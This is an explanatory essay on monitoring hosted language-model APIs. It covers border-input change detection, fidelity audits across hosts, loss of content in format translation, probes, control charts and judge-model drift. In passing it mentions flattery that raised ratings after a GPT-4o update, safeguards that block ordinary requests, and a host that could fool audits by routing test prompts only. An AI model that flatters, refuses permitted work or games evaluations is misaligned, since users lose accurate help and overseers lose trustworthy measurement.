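In February 2026 the same group (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues) published *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, which presents a method that needs only text. The method looks for *border inputs*, prompts after which the two most likely next tokens have nearly equal probability.

A model gives each candidate token a score before converting the scores to probabilities. With two candidates whose scores differ by d, the probability of the higher-scoring one at temperature T is

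1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

If two tokens' scores are tied, each token has a 50% chance of being sampled. If a small update then moves the scores apart by 0.05, the leading token's probability rises to only 51% at a temperature of 1, but to 99% at a temperature of 0.01. If the scores had started 1 apart, the same update would make no visible difference at the low temperature, because the leading token would be sampled practically every time before and after the update.

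The researchers send many short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one first token, called border inputs. These exist because rounding can reverse near-ties between tokens even at temperature zero. The researchers then collect 50 reference replies to each of five border inputs. For each later check, they collect three new replies per input and measure the total variation distance between the shares of each first token in the new replies and in the reference replies.

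Three replies to a single prompt would be weak evidence of a change. If two tokens are equally likely, all three replies will agree a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed. If the replies are independent, such agreement would occur by chance on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

The method had an AUC of 0.9 on altered copies of nine open-weight models, at a cost of $2.20 per endpoint per year. The best text-only alternative reached 0.61 at a similar cost and 0.88 at $67. A separate search of 131 commercial endpoints found border inputs on up to 78% of them. The method failed on two Amazon endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible.

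The researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public change log, which recorded that on 29 January the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. The newer model may well give better answers on average, but a customer who had tailored prompts and output formats to the old one could still have problems.

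### Comparing hosts of the same model

If the developer of an open-weight model runs an official service, an auditor can use that service as a baseline for other companies' versions of the model. The auditor can then compare services on the same day instead of comparing one service with its own past outputs.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, a study from Tencent published in August, did this for DeepSeek V4 Flash on the official service and six others. They calculated two measures:

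- **Average fidelity loss** compares how often the two services choose each option. The auditor sends each of 12 prompts 50 times, asking the model to pick a digit from a short list. If the official model picks digit i with probability pᵢ and the host picks it with probability qᵢ, the difference is the sum of qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) over all options. The researchers average this over the prompts and subtract the amount expected by chance. A host that picks two digits 80% and 20% of the time, when the official model splits them evenly, would score 0.19.
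- **Extreme fidelity loss** looks for occasional large deviations. The host writes 500 tokens in each of 20 runs, and the official model calculates how surprising each token is compared with what it would expect. The researchers average this difference over each run, ignore its sign, and examine the highest values.

They also ran Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent completes by typing computer commands.

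| Service | Average fidelity loss | Largest deviation in 20 runs | Terminal-Bench pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | −0.001 | 0.035 | 53.9% |
| Aliyun | 0.570 | 0.029 | 50.6% |
| Ark | 0.159 | 0.029 | 59.6% |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.188 | 0.020 | 42.7% |
| StreamLake | 0.295 | 0.050 | 58.4% |
| DeepInfra | 0.119 | 0.035 | 51.7% |
| DigitalOcean | 0.125 | 0.060 | 37.1% |

All six outside hosts differed significantly from the official model on the digit prompts, even after correction for multiple comparisons. Neither measure had much detectable association with accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, where the seven services scored between 69.7% and 74.7%. This is evidence against treating fidelity loss as a measure of quality, but it does not show that the hosts were equally good. Each score came from only 198 questions, so its margin of error is about 6 points. With seven services, a correlation would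 need to be at least about 0.75 to be significant.

Wu and colleagues suggest that extreme deviations may do more harm in long tasks. DigitalOcean, which had the largest deviation, passed 82.6% of the shortest quarter of Terminal-Bench tasks and 13.6% of the longest quarter. But the average pass rate of five other services also fell, from 76.5% to 28.2%. Of DigitalOcean's 56 failures, 47 were timeouts, which a slow service could cause without changing any token. StreamLake had the second-largest deviation but passed more tasks than the official service. The fidelity and agent tests also ran at different times.

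Moonshot AI, which develops the open-weight Kimi models, tests quality more directly. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a vendor verifier that the company released with Kimi K2.6 after users reported odd benchmark scores. Moonshot traced many of these reports to wrong sampling settings, and its own service now enforces the right ones. But on one benchmark, other companies' services scored very differently from Moonshot's, and further tests showed that such differences were widespread.

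The verifier first checks that a host enforces the required settings. It then tests the hosted model on reading text in images, reasoning about images, competition mathematics, tool calls and programming. A host can compare its results with those of Moonshot's own service, which scored 91.0 on OCRBench, 78.8 on MMMU Pro Vision and 98.4 on AIME 2025. The long mathematical answers are meant to reveal cache bugs and compression losses that would not show up in short answers. The AIME score averages 32 attempts at each of only 30 problems, so a host could match it and still have a fault that affects other kinds of input.

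A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Wu and colleagues count 4,000 requests for the verifier and 600 one-token requests for their average fidelity test. The fidelity test can run more often because it needs fewer requests, but the verifier can show whether a host does worse on particular tasks. A dishonest host could defeat either audit by recognising the test prompts and sending only those to the correct model.

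### Content lost between interface formats

An unchanged model can still receive a different conversation from the one the customer sent. Companies use different formats for requests, and gateways and programming libraries translate between them. For instance, Anthropic's format marks the result of an agent's failed tool call with an error flag. Google's Gemini format can also represent the failure, but some translators drop the flag, so the model receives the result as if the tool had worked.

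*Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (Liu, Han and colleagues, November 2026) presents a checker for information lost when a request is translated from one API's format to another's. The checker converts the original and translated requests into a common form, then applies 27 rules to check whether information such as roles, message order, error flags and links between tool calls and results has survived. It ignores differences in naming between formats, such as calling the assistant "model". It uses no language model and needs no reference translation. In tests written after the rules were finalized, it found 95 of 125 planted faults and wrongly flagged 2 of 100 harmless changes.

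The researchers ran 51 kinds of request through six configurations of translation software. Of the 685 completed translations, 127 (18.5%) met the target format's documented rules but had silently lost or changed prompt, role or tool information that the format could have preserved. They constructed the requests to cover many combinations of features, so 18.5% does not estimate the rate in real traffic. When they replayed valid requests recorded from coding agents, the figure was 4 of 98.

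Some of these losses changed what models did. In the tool-failure test, two Gemini models followed the instruction that depended on the error flag in 30 of 30 trials with the flag and in none of 30 without it. Another translator deleted a mid-conversation message telling the model to stop using the command shell. One Gemini model refused a later shell request in all 11 trials with the message and in none without it.

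A standard benchmark could easily miss both faults. Translating the requests caused no statistically detectable drop in accuracy on 100 school math problems from GSM8K. Those problems do not depend on a tool's error flag or on an instruction that arrives mid-conversation.

An auditor needs both the original and translated requests to run the checker, so the checker works best on software the customer can run. Google's hosted translation service hides the translated request, so the researchers tested it with conversations whose correct reply depended on one piece of information. The service passed 10 of the 11 tests and failed the other because it kept only the last of two system messages.

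### Changes without losses, and losses without detected changes

A detected change may not mean a loss of quality. The provider might have installed new hardware, changed a tokenizer or fixed a bug. The fidelity audit found six hosts whose outputs had shifted but whose science scores showed no clear difference.

An audit can also miss a real fault. A fixed probe works well for changes that affect the whole model, but many of the faults in earlier sections affected only some requests. When Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 24 hourly probes would have had only about an 18% chance of including at least one misrouted request. A single misrouted reply would have moved the average of the 24 replies by only a twenty-fourth of the difference between the servers.

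A probe sent straight to the model can fail to detect a fault in the harness. The 2026 changes to Claude Code affected the coding assistant but not direct users of the API, so sending "x" to the API would not have revealed them. Similarly, if a gateway corrupted accented letters, Welsh customers could get bad answers while the replies to "x" stayed the same.

Customers can partly close this gap by sending a fixed set of their own requests, including rare ones, through the same gateway and harness as their users' requests. They should save the replies while the service is working normally, because they may be unable to run the old model after the provider replaces it. They can rerun the set on a regular schedule and whenever a cheap probe raises an alarm, then grade the old and new replies and compare the grades with the McNemar test.

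The customer still can't reliably detect small losses. With 300 saved requests from one slice, 10% of which flip, a loss must be at least about 4.5 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

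## Monitoring answer quality on live traffic

A customer auditing a hosted model sees only the replies to its own requests. The operator can also see what users asked, what each part of the system did and how people reacted, but real requests seldom come with a correct answer to check replies against. The operator can check quality directly on a small number of requests, or monitor all of them using signals that are easier to collect but may have little to do with correctness.

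### Known-answer probes

A known-answer probe is a request whose correct answer the operator already knows. A program sends it through the live service on a schedule and grades the reply, so the check needs no person or judge model.

For the bank's assistant, a probe could log in as a test customer and ask in Welsh whether cancelling a standing order today will stop tomorrow's payment. The probe should enter the system where customers' requests do, so that it passes through the same load balancer, system prompt, memory and output code. A test account on internal servers may run a different configuration, and such a difference is partly why Anthropic's staff missed the deletion bug in Claude Code. Some probes should also recreate unusual conditions, such as a session resumed after two hours.

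Because the probes stay the same, the operator can compare today's result on each probe with its earlier results using the McNemar test. Running 200 probes a day on a service with 100,000 daily requests adds 0.2% to the traffic. Writing probes for rare slices and replacing probes that developers have tuned the system to pass is a larger burden than the added traffic.

Probes can easily miss a fault that affects few requests. If a router sends 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, a 95% chance of at least one probe reaching those servers requires about 373 independent probes, and the reply to that probe may still be correct. Probes also don't test kinds of request that nobody thought to include. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems, but it has not published how many faults those evaluations have caught.

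The best available evidence on how well fixed probes detect changes comes from tests of judge models. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade student essays and examined five model version changes. Scoring the same 20 essays before and after each change was enough to detect four of the five shifts with at least 86% power. Detecting the smallest shift required about 100 essays. These changes affected every essay, so detecting a fault confined to one slice of inputs would require a similar number of probes within that slice.

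### Grading a sample of real replies

Grading a random sample of live replies covers requests that the operator did not anticipate. It can reveal any drop in quality that the graders can recognise, but a grader who cannot see a customer's account may accept a fluent wrong answer about it.

Human grading is expensive. At two minutes per reply, grading 1,000 replies a day takes 33 hours of work. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) gives a price per call of $0.00156 for a strong judge model and $0.000195 for a cheap one, assuming about 600 input tokens. At those prices, the strong judge could grade 1,000 replies for $1.56, though long conversations would cost more.

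The number of grades needed to detect a loss depends heavily on whether the operator looks at slices separately. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 80% in a slice with 1% of traffic, and the operator already knows the normal accuracy well. For a single one-sided test, the required number of graded replies is

n = [(1.645 × σ₀ + 0.842 × σ₁) / δ]²

where δ is the drop, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a right-or-wrong grade before and after it. The constant 1.645 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and 0.842 sets the power at 80%.

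Within the slice, σ₀ = √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, σ₁ = √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, so detecting the change requires about 70 graded replies from the slice. If the operator grades 1,000 random replies a day, about ten come from this slice, so detection takes about a week.

Suppose the operator watches only the aggregate score, and accuracy elsewhere is also 90%. The aggregate falls from 90.0% to 89.9%, so δ is 0.001 and the test needs about 560,000 replies, which would take a year and a half at 1,000 a day. Both operators have the same grades, but only the first sorted them by slice. Assigning 100 of the 1,000 daily grades to the slice would shorten the first operator's wait from a week to less than a day.

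Monitoring more slices raises the chance of a false alarm. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 slices, each slice needs about 140 replies, which takes two weeks at ten replies a day.

Li compared pooled and separate monitoring of topics in a simulation with 1,498 graded replies from an existing data set. The simulated loss of quality affected one topic, and only replies that the cheap judge had overrated. When the loss was mild, the pooled monitor never raised an alarm, even when the strong judge graded 30% of replies. With the same number of grades, the separate monitor detected the loss in some runs.

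### Why daily testing causes false alarms

The example assumes that the operator waits a week to collect 70 replies and then tests once. In practice, people look at a dashboard every day. If each day's test uses new replies and has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79% even if nothing changes, the same as when testing 30 slices at once.

Repeated tests on a rolling window raise many false alarms, even though the tests are correlated because each shares most of its data with the one before. Li simulated streams of scores and ran a test at the 5% significance level on a rolling window after every new score. In streams with no change, this raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in one data set and 67% in another. In streams with a real change, some alarms came before the change.

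A *control chart* avoids this by setting the threshold for the whole period of monitoring. One common type, the CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum), keeps a running score. In the slice from the example, the operator could use these rules:

1. Start at zero.
2. Add 6 for each wrong reply and subtract 1 for each right one.
3. If the score falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches 30.

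The score falls by an average of 0.3 per reply at 90% accuracy, which keeps it near zero, and rises by an average of 0.4 per reply at 80% accuracy. On average, it reaches 30 about every 920 replies at normal accuracy, causing a false alarm, and about 61 replies after a fault starts. With ten graded replies a day, a false alarm occurs roughly every three months and detection takes about six days. Twenty such charts would together produce a false alarm about every five days, so an operator with many slices needs a higher threshold, which slows detection.

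A *sequential test* limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator looks. It works like a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with a stake of 1, doubles it after each wrong reply and multiplies it by 8/9 after each right one. If accuracy is still 90%, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. The test raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20, and by Ville's inequality the chance of this ever happening at 90% accuracy is at most 1 in 20. If accuracy is 80% from the first reply, the stake reaches 20 after about 75 replies on average.

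A monitor with a fixed bet size loses most of its stake during a long period of normal operation, which delays the alarm when a fault finally occurs. Li's monitor therefore sets the size of each bet from earlier results. On streams without a change, it raised a false alarm in about 3% of runs. Page–Hinkley, a relative of the CUSUM chart, also kept false alarms within its limit, but it detected a mild change in 8% of runs on one data set and 40% on the other. Li's monitor detected the same change in 97% and 83% of runs, respectively. These are Li's own comparisons on simulated streams, and a control chart tuned for small changes might do better.

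### When the judge changes

If a judge model's scores fall, the replies may have become worse or the judge may have changed. An operator who cannot distinguish the two might withdraw a good release or dismiss a real fault.

Two judges can agree with people about equally well and still use different scales. In Sunkavalli's tests, the judges' scores had similar correlations with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but their average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. All five version changes shifted the average, in one case by 133 points. A school that made that upgrade to its grading model would have seen an apparent drop in the quality of its students' writing. Calibrating each version against human-graded essays almost eliminated the 133-point difference.

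A new judge can also stop distinguishing good work from bad. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave the same research proposals to adjacent versions of three open-weight models. After the update from version 3.1 to 3.2, Mistral Small gave the same score to 93% of 300 proposals. The new version still wrote comments specific to each proposal, so someone who read only the comments might not have noticed. A control chart of such a judge's scores would look very steady and would probably not show the next real fault. The same version could still distinguish good code reviews from bad ones, so the operator has to test a judge on the kind of reply it will grade.

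Zhang and Yang distinguish three outcomes of a judge update. If scores shift but items keep their order, the operator can recalibrate the scale. If the order changes, the operator has to rescore the old replies with the new judge. If most items get the same score, the operator should not use the new judge. They propose an audit of about 200 calls on items of known quality to identify the outcome. The audit's thresholds are provisional because Zhang and Yang set them after seeing much of their data and then checked them on only two further model updates.

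Li runs a similar check continuously. The judge rescores anchors, a fixed set of human-graded items, at regular intervals. A change in the product cannot affect these items, so a shift in their scores points to a change in the judge. In one test, Li replaced the strong judge with a slightly more lenient model and had the current judge score one of 200 anchors after every five live items. The monitor detected the judge's change in all 60 runs on assistant replies and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one anchor check per 20 live items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each data set. In another test, with a simulated harsher judge and too few anchors, the monitor wrongly attributed the shift to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

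Anchors cannot detect a loss of accuracy caused by new kinds of request. *PromptOps* (2026) counts this as judge drift, because an unchanged judge can agree less with people when the traffic changes. People have to grade recent replies to detect this. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service where people grade about 300 outputs a week. The sample includes outputs that the judge approved, sent back for revision and rejected, so graders can find good answers that the judge blocked. The team retunes the judge if its agreement with the majority of graders falls more than two standard deviations below the average grader's. This rule is most lenient where graders disagree most. A weekly sample of 300 would contain only about three outputs from a slice with 1% of traffic unless the team oversampled it.

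Asking the same judge to score an answer several times is a poor substitute for human grades. In Sunkavalli's tests, averaging a judge's repeated scores made them more consistent but not more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) likewise found that repeated samples from a judge add little when the samples' errors are correlated.

### Ratings and user behaviour

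Users rate some replies without being asked, for example by pressing a thumbs-down button. These ratings cost almost nothing to collect and can come from any part of the traffic, but only a small, unrepresentative share of users provide them.

Suppose users press thumbs-down on 2% of wrong replies and 0.2% of right ones. A slice with 1,000 requests a day would receive about 3.8 negative ratings a day at 90% accuracy and 5.6 at 80%. A single test with the same false alarm rate and power as before would detect this drop in accuracy after about eight days, nearly as fast as grading ten replies a day. If the operator counted ratings only for the whole service, the same fault would add 1.8 to a normal daily total of 380, and detection would take about two years.

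This works only if people's rating habits stay constant. Moving the thumbs-down button somewhere more visible could change the ratings more than the fault does. Ratings also miss errors that users cannot see. The bank's customer may rate the reply about her standing order highly and discover the mistake only when the payment leaves her account. Flattery can even raise ratings, as the GPT-4o update showed.

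User behaviour provides more data than ratings because every user leaves some record of it. Useful measures include how often people repeat a question, edit the system's work, leave in the middle of a task or ask for a human. Each of these can also happen when the system has answered well. For example, a conversation can end after one reply because the answer was right or because the user gave up. A rise in repeated questions from one slice of traffic is a good reason to grade more replies there, but it does not show that accuracy has fallen.

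### Length, refusals, drift and coherence

Other signals measure properties of a reply's text but not whether the reply is correct. One example is *embedding drift*, a change in the distribution of request or reply embeddings.

| Signal | What it can catch | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply length | Cut-off replies, a new length limit | A wrong answer of normal length | Almost none |
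| Refusal rate | Safeguards that block ordinary requests | A confident wrong answer | A small classifier |
| Embedding drift | New topics, unexpected languages | "The payment will stop" instead of "will not stop" | One embedding per text |
| Coherence | Garbled or contradictory reasoning | Sound reasoning from a wrong fact | At least one model call per reply |
| Stability | Replies that vary more when repeated | The same wrong answer every time | Several replies per request |

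All of these signals can also change when quality has not. Refusals should rise during a wave of harmful requests, and replies should get shorter after a developer asks for brevity. The signals are most useful for catching obvious faults, such as Thai characters in English replies, and for deciding which replies to grade.

Coherence and stability can be as misleading as length when used to judge answer quality. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Ali Şenol tested both measures on 100-turn conversations. Each turn updated records such as a budget or an inventory and asked a question, and a program calculated the correct answer. Accuracy for three models fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. When the models instead received a correct summary of the records at each turn, accuracy after turn 20 was between 65% and 71%.

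Şenol had GPT-4o-mini answer each question several times and measured stability as the similarity of its written reasoning across those answers. From the first five turns to the last 20, accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, while stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Coherence, which is lower when adjacent reasoning steps contradict each other, fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. In a separate replay of shorter tasks, GPT-4o-mini's coherence and stability both rose as accuracy fell. Both measures can hold up while accuracy falls because a model that has recorded the wrong balance can still reason from it consistently.

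Şenol also tried five standard change detectors, including CUSUM and Page–Hinkley, on these and other measures. None gave reliable early warning across models. In the long conversations, detectors using measures other than accuracy caught at most 11% of the planned changes in difficulty within 33 turns. One reason is that accuracy had already collapsed in the conversations meant to serve as the baseline. By design, the monitor also could not raise an alarm before turn 40, while the first change in some conversations came at turn 34.

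With the correct summary in place, the baseline was healthy, but a simple coherence rule still did poorly. For Llama-3 70B, it flagged 11 of 18 changed conversations and 6 of 12 unchanged ones. For Gemma 3 12B, it flagged 16 of 18 and 3 of 12, which suggests some signal but too many false alarms.

One conversation also contains too little data to detect a moderate loss. Şenol calculates that a single test on 20 right-or-wrong answers can detect a fall in accuracy from 80% only if the fall is at least 24 points. Pooling the same 20 turns from six conversations lowers this minimum to 10 points, and pooling them from 18 conversations lowers it to 5. Testing after each of 67 turns raises the three minimums to 38, 15 and 9 points. An operator should therefore pool conversations of the same kind. The study's models are small or old and its tasks are narrow, so the size of the collapse may not apply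 to current systems, but the limit on what can be detected from 20 answers does not depend on the model.

### Seven failure modes that standard metrics miss

Bajaj's *Evaluation Blindness* cites *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) for the finding that no standard metric detected more than two of seven kinds of failure in live agent systems. Pandey's evidence is weaker than the citation suggests.

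Pandey describes seven failures from systems that handle about a billion events a day. In one, a service that supplied customer profiles began to time out, and the agent received old or default values in the correct format. It approved requests it should have rejected, and the logs showed no failures. In another, the same access request got different decisions depending on whether it came from a web page or an API. The other five are an early mistake that later steps build on, outputs that become too repetitive, wrong explanations for right decisions, shortcuts taken under heavy load, and optimisation for clicks that makes outputs less useful.

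The claim about two out of seven comes from a table in which Pandey judged whether each metric would detect each failure. Accuracy gets partial credit for two failures, the benchmarks AgentBench and MT-Bench for one each, and two measures of text similarity for none. No standard metric gets full credit for any failure, while Pandey's own monitoring framework gets full credit for all seven.

Pandey's experiments used synthetic data, although Pandey writes in the limitations section that they used public benchmarks. To simulate repetitive outputs, Pandey reduced the number of output categories from 20 to 3 while holding accuracy at 86% to 88%. The framework's diversity score, which is the number of categories divided by the number of outputs, therefore fell from 0.200 to 0.030. Bajaj calls this case empirical, but accuracy stayed flat because Pandey designed the simulation that way. Entropy,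 which Pandey recommends as an early warning, was slightly higher in the fourth week than in the first, even though the first week had more than twice as many categories. Bajaj discloses that Pandey also classified incidents for Bajaj's paper, so the two papers are not fully independent.

The descriptions are still useful as a list of events to record. An operator can log every time a tool returns incomplete data or the system takes a shortcut to meet a time limit, then grade extra replies from those requests. Logging these events takes little effort and identifies a group of requests that sorting by language or topic would miss.

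### Limits on reading conversations

Human graders need permission to read what users wrote. During the 2025 faults, privacy controls limited Anthropic's engineers' access to user conversations. An operator who can read only the conversations that users submit as feedback will see many from people who noticed a problem and few from people who believed a wrong answer.

Removing personal details before grading can also remove evidence the grader needs. For example, a grader may not be able to tell whether tomorrow's payment will stop without seeing when the bank processes payments from that account. A judge model can grade the full conversation and store only a score and the name of the slice, but then people can't check those scores.

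The operator could ask some users for permission to read the replies they receive. If 5% of users in a slice with 1,000 daily requests agreed, and they used the service about as much as others, reviewers could read about 50 replies a day and reach 70 in two days. However, people who discuss debts or illness may be less willing to agree, so the sample could miss a fault that mainly affects them.

Rules that hide small groups protect privacy but also hide rare-input failures. If a dashboard shows only groups with at least 50 conversations a day, a slice with 20 never appears. Reporting that slice weekly would bring it above 50 but delay detection. Probes avoid the privacy problem because they contain no customer data, but they cover only the situations their writers imagined.

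### How practitioners monitor their systems

Most teams appear to rely on people more than on any of these automatic signals. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025, analysed 86 agent systems in production or pilot use, and interviewed 20 teams. Human review was the main evaluation method for 74% of the deployed systems, supplemented by judge models and other methods. They report that 75% of teams had no formal benchmark and relied instead on A/B tests or expert feedback.

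Human review suits many of these systems because 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Review would be harder to sustain for an agent that works alone for hours. The survey respondents came partly from AI events and the researchers' own networks, and the interviews focused on successful deployments, so the percentages do not describe all companies. Practice may also have changed since 2025.

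*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 19 practitioners, found that teams often began with "vibe checks", in which someone tries the product and forms an impression. The paper describes these checks as a reasonable response to systems whose quality is hard to define, and recommends making them more systematic. It also cites a study of Microsoft teams by Nahar and colleagues, in which 76.6% of testing effort was manual and only 36.3% of teams had proper evaluation mechanisms.

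Some of the practitioners collected plenty of evaluation data but could not use it, because they could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the document retrieval or the model. Known-answer probes can help. The operator sends a question with a known answer to the model alone, with the correct documents supplied, and then sends the same question through the whole product. If the model answers correctly on its own but repeatedly fails in the product, the fault is probably in the surrounding software, and the operator should next check the logs of what that software retrieved and sent to the model.
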